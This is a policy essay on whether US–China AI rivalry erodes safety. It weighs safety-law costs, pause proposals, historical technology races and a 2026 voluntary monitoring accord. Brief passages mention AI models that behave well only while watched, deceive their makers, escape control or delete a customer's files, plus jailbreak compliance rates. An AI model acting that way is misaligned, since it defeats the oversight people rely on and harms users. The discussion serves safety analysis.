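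It is uncertain how much Chinese labs have gained by using US models to train their own. In "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals" (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw this as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters it was one factor among several.

Dario Amodei has argued that if American labs slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". This assumes that Chinese labs would keep their pace without better American models to learn from. If the US official is right about distillation, slowing American labs would slow Chinese labs too, and the United States has more time than the table suggests. If distillation is a minor factor, Amodei's warning is about right. Either way, American labs can make copying harder without slowing their own research.

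### What would safety measures cost?

Alexander and Krishnan argued in late 2025 about whether rivalry with China leaves room for safety. Alexander defended laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, report dangerous results, and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

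METR and another nonprofit, Apollo Research, already do similar tests, and Alexander guessed that their annual budgets were $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested about 1%, ten times his figure. He added perhaps another 1% for the rules that campaigners would probably want next, such as independent audits. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold.

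By Alexander's estimate of what a tenfold advantage is worth, that is a loss of three to six days. Even if the rules added 20%, ten times his estimate, the loss would be one to two months.

Krishnan thought this was the wrong way to count. He compared safety staff to Facebook's legal department, which he put at about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. That is 2.5% of the staff, but he argued that they slow the company down by much more, because everyone else has to wait for them. He accepted that they might prevent enough trouble to be worth the delay, but said that rules change how fast a whole organisation can try things and tend to grow over time.

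Alexander replied in the comments that he had already included delay when he multiplied the cost by ten, and that Krishnan was therefore counting it twice. Krishnan answered that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he himself saw it as a limit on speed.

A tax on each training run reduces the American lead once, but a lower speed reduces it a little more every year. If rules made American labs 10% slower for good and China's speed stayed the same, a seven-month lead would disappear in about six years. If they made labs 1% slower, it would last nearly sixty. So Krishnan's objection is serious only if the slowdown is much bigger than 1%, and he never estimated it. Alexander did, but he relied on conversations with unnamed lab employees rather than any measurement. The leading labs also already do much of what these laws require, so requiring it adds less of a burden.

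Events since then suggest that the laws cost less than other safety measures. OpenAI's extra monitoring and partial training pause after the Hugging Face break-in cost more than Alexander's 1%, but OpenAI is still ahead of every Chinese lab.

Neither writer was discussing a pause. Alexander noted that most supporters of a pause want China to pause too, and he didn't claim that the United States could stop alone without losing ground. If it stopped developing new models for six months while China continued at full speed, most of its lead would be gone. Delaying a release would reduce the lead much less. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public in April 2026, it gave up sales, but its researchers could keep working.

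The safety rules that legislators have passed so far would not cause the United States to lose its lead, but a long pause by the United States alone probably would.

Safety measures can also help a country stay ahead. Alexander pointed out that SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect model weights from theft, and that chips that reveal their location would make smuggling harder. Krishnan replied that labs already have good reasons to guard their weights, and that stolen weights didn't seem to explain China's progress. The accusations of September 2026 fit his view fairly well, since a lab can distil a model even if its weights are secure.

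### Would losing be worse than hurrying?

If AI is an ordinary technology, losing the race would be unpleasant but bearable. Krishnan wrote that in such a world, "Losing means we're Europe". The argument for hurrying is strongest if superintelligence is coming soon and will give the winner lasting power over everyone else. But an AI that powerful would also be very dangerous if its makers couldn't control it, so it makes little sense for people who fear China using superintelligence as a weapon to dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

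Rendall and colleagues raise several more objections to Aschenbrenner's argument. A president who controlled the world's only superintelligence could become a dictator too. China might attack to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Finally, Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States would use its lead to make AI safe, but Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment.

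They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Even an official who would make that choice should prefer that neither country has to make it. If misalignment is likely enough, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each country does best to hold back as long as the other does too, so mutual restraint becomes possible.

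Some evidence suggests that a Chinese victory would be worse for safety as well as for freedom. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show that Chinese labs did less to prevent misuse, but nobody has good evidence about which country's labs would be better at controlling a superintelligence.

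When O'Callahan signed "Pacing the Frontier", he noted that a government obsessed with keeping power also has a strong motive to prevent any AI from taking it. But officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, as they did after Chernobyl. An engineer who found that a Chinese model was deceiving its makers might be afraid to report it.

Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent dictatorship is reasonable, and anyone who thinks alignment will be easy should give it a lot of weight. But that fear doesn't justify taking every risk to prevent one, because a misaligned superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it.

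### Does talk of a race help to create one?

In their 2018 paper "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage", Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), writing that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Some of these actors believe the story, but technology companies also gain from it because it gives them an argument against regulation and for public support.

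In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China publicly recommended that the United States try to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A Chinese planner who took this seriously could easily reason as Aschenbrenner did and decide that China should race too.

The usual reply is that the rivalry is real whatever people call it. Both countries' armed forces want AI, their companies compete for the same customers, and China Daily celebrates a narrowing gap that American newspapers worry about. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line where one side wins. It prefers "a continuing contest for advantage", but it recommends much the same policies as people who talk of a race.

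Both sides have a point, because they are partly discussing different things. The United States and China would be rivals even if every politician stopped using the word "race". Rivalry over exports, factories and drones doesn't by itself require anyone to hurry towards superintelligence, but believing that the other country is about to build it might. There is little direct evidence, though, that American speeches have changed Chinese policy. The chip controls have probably done more than any speech to convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to hold their country back.

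### How Washington uses the argument

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to Kimi K3 in July 2026 by arguing that the United States couldn't afford to slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Alexander had already criticised Sacks for opposing safety rules while trying to loosen the controls on chips. Large chip sales to China could cut the US lead in new computing power from more than tenfold to about twofold, according to the Institute for Progress' figures. Anyone mainly concerned with beating China would worry about losing that lead long before they worried about a 1% increase in training costs.

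The U.S. administration still gives some weight to safety. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about safety and national security. A strong new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came out during the debate.

President Trump's statements varied during the autumn. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, and Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in "Trump says AI risks can be managed". That position is more sensible because it allows any rule that would set the country back only slightly. But on 19 November,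 according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations", he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and said "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

None of this establishes how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead first how big it should be, and nobody had a clear answer. When Chinese models do badly on benchmarks, people point instead to China's advantages in electricity, data or engineers. Qian thinks these matter much less than they seem. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the extra power to train better models if it lacks the chips. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

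If the size of the gap between American and Chinese models decided American policy, politicians should have become more willing to regulate as Chinese models fell further behind between July and November. Trump's remark about guardrails might be a small sign that they did, but his speech two weeks later was not.

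## What happened to safety in earlier technology races?

Twice in the last century, long before anyone worried about Chinese AI, the United States hurried to build dangerous weapons because it feared a rival that turned out to be far behind. Technologists cite both episodes when they argue about AI, along with spaceflight, steamboats, airliners and genetic engineering. Haste or secrecy killed people in several of these races, but in one the competitors all agreed to stop.

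### Fear of a German bomb

German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Hitler would soon have an atomic bomb, and Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about it. The US government eventually responded with the Manhattan Project.

Hitler's government decided in June 1942 not to attempt anything like the Manhattan Project. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, gives three reasons in *Are you really in a race?* The Germans thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They needed the workers and materials for other weapons. And the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't guarantee that a chain reaction would stop once it had started.

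Belfield therefore considers the race a mistake that may have brought nuclear weapons forward by ten years. Ord (2022) argues in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that racing was reasonable given what people knew. In April 1942 German researchers built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Germany also spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the whole Manhattan Project, so it could have paid for a bomb.

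Ord has the better argument about the early years of the war, because it was hard to learn the truth about a German bomb from outside Germany. A historian in the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* argues that Americans could be confident there was no such bomb only after they reached German scientists in late 1944.

But the work continued after the original reason for it was gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he heard the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

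Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that his colleagues most often stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. Security officers had forbidden him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his example couldn't persuade his colleagues to leave too.

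#### Would the air catch fire?

The project's scientists did investigate the worst danger they could think of. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a bomb might create enough heat to start a nuclear reaction in the air or water, which could then spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, reported this to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take such a risk. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that such a reaction couldn't happen.

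A fuller report is dated 1946, the year after the first test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's main conclusion, that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", because hot air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it. The three scientists who wrote the report deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Even so, in the copy held by Los Alamos National Laboratory, they end by calling further work highly desirable, because their argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

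Ord gives the scientists credit for checking but is uneasy about how they did it. Because the project was secret, nobody outside it could review the calculations, and the people doing them wanted the bomb to work. In 1954, scientists from the same laboratory made a serious mistake about the hydrogen bomb used in a test called Castle Bravo. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add nothing to the explosion. It added more than the form they were counting on, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted. The fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That mistake makes it hard to be sure that the earlier calculation had less than a 1% chance of a major error.

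The bomb's developers took less care over smaller dangers. Nobody warned the ranchers who lived near the first atomic test in New Mexico, and fallout drifted over their land. By the end of 1945, the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people. Those deaths resulted from a decision to use the weapon, and more careful engineering wouldn't have prevented them.

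The danger from nuclear weapons has never ended. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted to make the Soviets partners before the bomb was ready, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea. Ord points out that the plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies were already sending the secrets home. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

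### The missile gap

The fear of Soviet missiles began with real Soviet successes. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. By the following summer, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs within two or three years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages".

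In the summer of 1961, the US officially estimated that the Soviet Union had 50–100 working ICBM launchers. That September, analysts cut the estimate to 10–25 because of new evidence, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The Air Force's head of intelligence dissented and kept to about 50. The Soviet Union probably had only four launchers outside its test range, all at one site. The United States had about forty missiles by then.

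Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study for the CIA and the Kennedy Library, blame the error on Soviet secrecy and bluffing, poor sources and biased analysis. They also say the worry was justified at the time, since the Soviet tests had succeeded. But the US Army and Navy doubted the gap, and their dissent was sidelined, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). The Air Force, which would get most of the new missiles, was the last to give up the high estimates.

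Fear of a missile gap led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen weapons programmes at once, so both it and the Soviet Union entered the age of ICBMs sooner. That made a war by mistake more likely, because a president who is warned of a missile attack has only minutes to decide what to do. Nobody died because of the missile gap, and skipped tests weren't really the problem. The missiles stayed even after spy planes and satellites showed that the gap was imaginary.

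Later American forecasts of Soviet missile forces were sometimes accurate or too low, although people often conclude from this episode that a feared rival is usually weaker than it looks. In September 1961, the same analysts who had reduced the estimate predicted 75–125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963. An October 1963 estimate published by the State Department put the number in service at 105–120. The main forecast was therefore good, though the Air Force's forecast of 250 was about double the later estimate. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) showed that American officials underestimated how fast Soviet forces would grow in the years after the missile gap. A better lesson is that finding out what a rival is doing can be more useful than another missile programme.

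### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967 the American astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire while rehearsing a launch. NASA was racing the Soviet Union to the moon, and President Kennedy had promised a landing before 1970. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, so even a small spark could start a fierce fire. The cabin also contained a lot of flammable nylon and Velcro. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the hot gas held it shut.

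The rocket had no fuel in it, so NASA hadn't classed the rehearsal as hazardous and had prepared poorly for a rescue. The official review board found vulnerable wiring, leaky plumbing and careless workmanship, but never identified the exact cause of the spark. An executive at General Electric had warned NASA about the risk of fire a few months earlier.

Hurry was part of the problem. Engineers ordered hundreds of changes to the spacecraft after the manufacturer had delivered it. But NASA had chosen pure oxygen years earlier because it made the cabin lighter and simpler, and had used it on every previous crewed flight without a fire. Confidence from that success probably contributed as much as the race did.

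NASA flew no astronauts for 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire. It fitted the spacecraft with a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced most of the flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin's air for launches. It also kept testing rockets without crews. In July 1969 it landed two people on the moon, ahead of Kennedy's deadline and the Soviets.

The Soviet programme was in worse shape. In April 1967 Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his Soyuz spacecraft failed. Engineers had found many faults during the hurried preparation for the flight. The rocket meant for a Soviet moon landing never flew successfully. NASA could therefore stop for a long time without losing the race, though it didn't know that at the time.

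Soviet secrecy also hid a useful warning. In 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died of burns after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the public didn't learn of it until the 1980s. NASA might have paid attention to a cosmonaut's death, but it had already ignored several fires in American test chambers.

### Exploding steamboats

American steamboat owners competed on speed and price, and they favored high-pressure engines because they were light, cheap and powerful. The boilers often burst. The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions between 1816 and 1848, in which 2,562 people died.

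The public blamed steamboat explosions on captains who raced one another, sometimes fairly. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati while its captain was showing off its speed, and well over 100 people died. But many boats exploded when they weren't racing. In "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the historian John Burke describes weak iron, poor designs and badly trained engineers, at a time when even experts disagreed about why boilers burst. These problems would have caused explosions even if one company had held a monopoly on river traffic.

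In July 1838, Congress required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. The law achieved little because it didn't say how to test a boiler and the owners paid the inspectors. In 1852, after more disasters, Congress passed a much stronger law. Federal inspectors tested each boiler with water at well above its working pressure, set a limit on steam pressure, and licensed engineers and pilots. Deaths from explosions fell sharply.

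The 1852 law also removed a disadvantage for careful owners. Before it, an owner who paid for a stronger boiler had higher costs than a rival who didn't, and passengers couldn't tell the two boilers apart. The law didn't eliminate the danger. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a hastily patched boiler and far too many people aboard, exploded, and more than 1,100 died.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with engines that burned less fuel. Boeing had been considering a completely new plane. Then American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, decided to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing chose the quicker option of putting new engines on the 737, which it had designed in the 1960s.

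The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The final version acted on readings from a single sensor. Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also wanted to avoid extra simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed it.

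In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that airline pilots would respond within four seconds. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that competition with the Airbus A320neo had put Boeing under tremendous financial pressure to cut costs and keep the 737 MAX on schedule. It also blamed the FAA, which had let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking on its behalf. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators around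 the world grounded them after the second crash, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

Of the historical cases, this one best supports the claim that competition undermines safety. Boeing hurried the design in direct response to a rival's product, and investigators traced specific bad decisions to that pressure. But Airbus faced the same competition, and the A320neo has had no comparable disaster, so competition can't be the whole explanation. The shortcuts also hurt Boeing, since the crashes cost it more than $20 billion, which suggests that its managers misjudged the company's interests.

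### When the rivals stopped

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about experiments that could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and about experiments that would put genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. Several of the eleven were leaders in the field, and the request applied to their own work too.

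As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments that might be more dangerous. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded. The Future of Life Institute later also drew up its AI principles at Asilomar.

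Several conditions favored the pause. It covered a small set of experiments and lasted about seven months. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most of them depended on public money. No one had a product to sell yet, and researchers had plenty of other interesting work to do in the meantime.

By 1977 several groups were racing to make insulin with bacteria, which put more strain on the rules. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the authorities hadn't yet certified as safe, and said they destroyed the results when they realised. A Harvard group took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England, but failed. The start-up Genentech and its partners were the first to succeed, in 1978, using artificial DNA that the rules didn't cover.

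The case shows that competing scientists can all hold back for a few months without a law, an inspector or proof of danger. Nobody is known to have been harmed, but the experiments turned out to be much safer than many people had feared, so the case can't show that a pause prevents disasters.

### Biologists racing to publish

We can't tell from these stories how much less careful people become when they have a rival. The best measurement comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied about 20,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when a team collected its data and when it submitted the result. The archive also scores each structure on how well it fits the evidence, which measures the quality of the work separately from how interesting it is.

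Hill and Stein first estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone started working on it. They used features such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

Important proteins were about 60% more likely to have two teams working on them at once. Scientists also finished them about two and a half months sooner, and their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The quality might be lower because important proteins are harder to work on, but adjusting for size and complexity reduced the difference by only about a tenth. There could still be difficulties missing from the data.

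For a stricter test, Hill and Stein compared other laboratories with publicly funded groups whose job was to work out as many different structures as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had less reason to care about being first. If important proteins are harder for everyone, these groups should also have done worse on them. Hill and Stein therefore subtracted the pattern in these groups from the pattern in other laboratories.

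| Important proteins compared with unimportant ones | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | About 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| After subtracting the pattern in the public groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

A drop of 0.4 standard deviations would lower an average structure to about the 34th percentile, which is a substantial effect. The true effect could be larger, because the public groups probably cared a little about being first too, or smaller, if the two kinds of laboratory faced different hidden difficulties.

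When Hill and Stein simply compared structures that actually had a rival team with those that didn't, the contested ones were finished about five months sooner but were not measurably worse. They argue that this comparison misses most of the pressure, because laboratories work in secret and react to the rivals they fear. That is plausible. iSchools, an association of university departments, describes a separate survey in which structural biologists put their chance of being beaten to a result at 27% on average. Hill and Stein could find a rival for only about 3% of the structures in the archive. They may have missed some races, but the biologists seem to have overestimated their competition.

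Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which scientists from several fields read about an imaginary project, with the level of competition varied at random. Those who read that competition was strong said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but because the competition was assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by competitive projects being harder.

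The haste hurt other scientists. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too blurred to be much use for designing drugs. Later teams repaired most of the damage by repeating the work, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The public groups maintained quality even though they submitted their structures about a year sooner than ordinary laboratories on average. They were faster mainly because they seldom stopped to write a paper.

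### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | Rivals | Could outsiders see failures? | Who bore the harm | Regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Several countries, all behind the US | No | People in Japan and near test sites | None outside the project | The bomb worked, and an arms race followed |
| Missile gap | Two | No | Nobody directly, though everyone faced a higher risk of war | None | Photographs disproved the gap, but the missiles stayed |
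| Apollo 1 | Two | Yes in the US, no in the Soviet Union | Three astronauts | NASA checked itself | A 20-month stop, then a moon landing |
| Steamboats | Many | Yes | Passengers and crew | Weak from 1838, strong from 1852 | Far fewer deaths after 1852 |
| 737 MAX | Two | Only after the crashes | Passengers and crew | Yes, but it relied on Boeing | A 20-month grounding and a redesign |
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | Not easily | Nobody known | None until 1976 | The pause held and led to rules |
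| Protein structures | Usually one other team, if any | Yes, from public scores | Later researchers | None | Faster, worse work that others repaired |

Boeing's position in 2011 most resembles that of a frontier lab today. In both industries, a few powerful companies compete, a rival's announcement can set the schedule, and a company's own staff do most of the safety checks. OpenAI's nine days of testing before Google's conference fit this pattern. The main difference, which makes AI look worse, is that Boeing needed a regulator's approval before it could sell the plane, whereas American labs don't need approval to release a model.

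Steamboats and airliners became safer because their failures were obvious. Investigators could study the wreckage, and each accident killed only the people on board or nearby. AI companies can learn the same way when a coding agent deletes a customer's files. But they might not notice that a model behaves well only while people are watching, and if such a model escaped control, the damage might be too great for anyone to learn from it. Even with steamboats, people died in explosions for more than thirty years before Congress passed a law that worked.

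The risk that the air would catch fire is closer to what people like Yudkowsky fear, because one mistake could have killed everyone. The physicists could use well-tested theories to calculate the danger, and they became convinced it was practically zero before they built anything. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a superintelligence. Many AI researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe, and the labs have continued to develop AI.

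Apollo is the most encouraging precedent for a lab considering a pause to fix something. But NASA had no American competitor, and its Soviet rival was failing. A frontier lab has close rivals at home and in China, so it would lose much more ground during a 20-month pause like Apollo's. However, Chinese AI is easier to check than Soviet missiles were, because anyone can download and test the open models, though not a secret project.

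Like "Pacing the Frontier", Berg's letter was signed by leading competitors. But Berg and his colleagues stopped their own experiments at once, whereas the AI employees asked a government to help develop ways of slowing down later. The AI employees also work for companies with many billions of dollars at stake. Berg warned in 2008 that it might be too late for this kind of agreement once company scientists dominated a field.

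Ord suggests treating the bomb's history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which is about as much weight as any of these cases deserves. They can help us notice dangers, such as a regulator that depends on the company it regulates, but we can't use them to estimate how likely those dangers are, because people remember races in which something went badly wrong. Airlines and aircraft makers have competed fiercely for decades while flying has become far safer, and few people call that a technology race. Supporters of a pause are selective too, and often cite recombinant DNA.

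Some failures are also missing from the record. The Soviet Union hid Bondarenko's death for about 25 years, and other governments and companies have probably hidden accidents that we still don't know about. A race that killed everyone would be missing too, because no historian would have survived to write about it.

Hill and Stein avoided this problem by studying thousands of projects, most of them unknown outside the field. A similar study of AI would need data on how long each lab tested every model, how much computing power it used for safety, and how close its nearest rival was at the time. Most of those figures are known only to the labs.

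## What could let rivals slow down together?

A few leading scientists were enough to start the pause on recombinant DNA, and Katja Grace suspects that a few executives could do the same for AI. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) names Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. All four say AI poses a huge risk to humanity but keep building it. She asks what would stop them if they agreed to pause together. They are rich, clever and good at getting their way, and one has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making alliances. China's leader would have to agree too, but Grace thinks he can probably be reasoned with and that the executives probably have something he wants.

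Her question soon got a partial test. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower development in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). All four now publicly agreed on the general direction, but they didn't pause. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony".

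The executives may not have wanted the pause that Grace had in mind. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that in November Amodei called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first is about rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, competition isn't Anthropic's only reason to keep developing AI.

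An executive who wanted to stop would still have to persuade investors and researchers. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so Amodei now answers to many more investors. Researchers who dislike a pause can leave for a company that hasn't joined it.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond thinks the labs feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees. In comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, he argued that AI had become so dangerous that no one at a frontier lab should be working on new capabilities, and that each lab that stopped would make it easier for the others to stop. He added that this depends on how great the danger is, which also determines whether a race is a stag hunt. But a lab that stops first needs its rivals to follow, and in Gan's model they only slow down somewhat.

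Grace is right that few enough people are involved for an agreement to be possible. She hasn't shown that it would be easy, because the people she names disagree about whether they want one.

### What restraint costs

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the common view that economic pressure makes it hopeless to hold a technology back. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries barely pursue genetic changes to babies, though they never explicitly agreed to hold back, and China imprisoned a scientist who made such changes. However, a country that is second to clone people loses very little, so restraint on cloning is weak evidence that rivals would slow a technology that might decide wars.

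Her list also shows that caution can lead to deaths. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Slowing AI development could also delay new medicines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he entered the field because he thought AI would be the best way to find treatments faster.

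He now thinks some delay would do more good than harm. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The harm from a delay also depends on what slows down. If labs held back only their most capable new models, scientists could keep using the existing ones to look for drugs.

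### What makes cooperation easier

In "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield set out five conditions that help competing developers cooperate. The frontier labs meet some of these conditions much better than others.

| Cooperation is easier if | Frontier labs in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each developer trusts the others to cooperate | They hide how fast their research is going |
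| All of them gain a lot when everyone cooperates | They would gain time for safety work, but disagree about how much they need |
| A developer loses little by cooperating alone | The American leaders are a few months apart at most, so a long delay could cost a lab its position |
| A developer gains little by exploiting others' restraint | It could gain a lot, especially if AI speeds up AI research |
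| All of them suffer when nobody cooperates | The Hugging Face break-in made this easier to believe |

Fear of a shared disaster has grown in 2026, but labs can't learn what their rivals are doing from fear alone. A useful agreement has to change one of the other conditions, or make a step in the argument that competition undermines safety no longer true.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They committed to four layers of controls:

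1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is two pages long and voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard points out that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

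If all the signatories keep their word, a careful lab won't be the only one paying for audits. That weakens the second step of the argument, because a lab doesn't fall behind by taking a precaution that its rivals also take. But each company hires its own auditor, a weakness the accord shares with the steamboat law of 1838. The auditors also report to that company's board, so a lab still can't tell whether its rivals are keeping their word. And a lab that follows all four layers can still develop AI as fast as it likes.

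The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings may be more useful than the four layers if they produce a test that every lab has to pass.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's September essay proposed a more ambitious kind of inspection. He wanted every frontier lab to let in "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's, who could check whether the lab follows the practices it claims to follow. He expected voluntary agreements between labs to work better if evaluators could verify them.

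Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October. Anthropic said in "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

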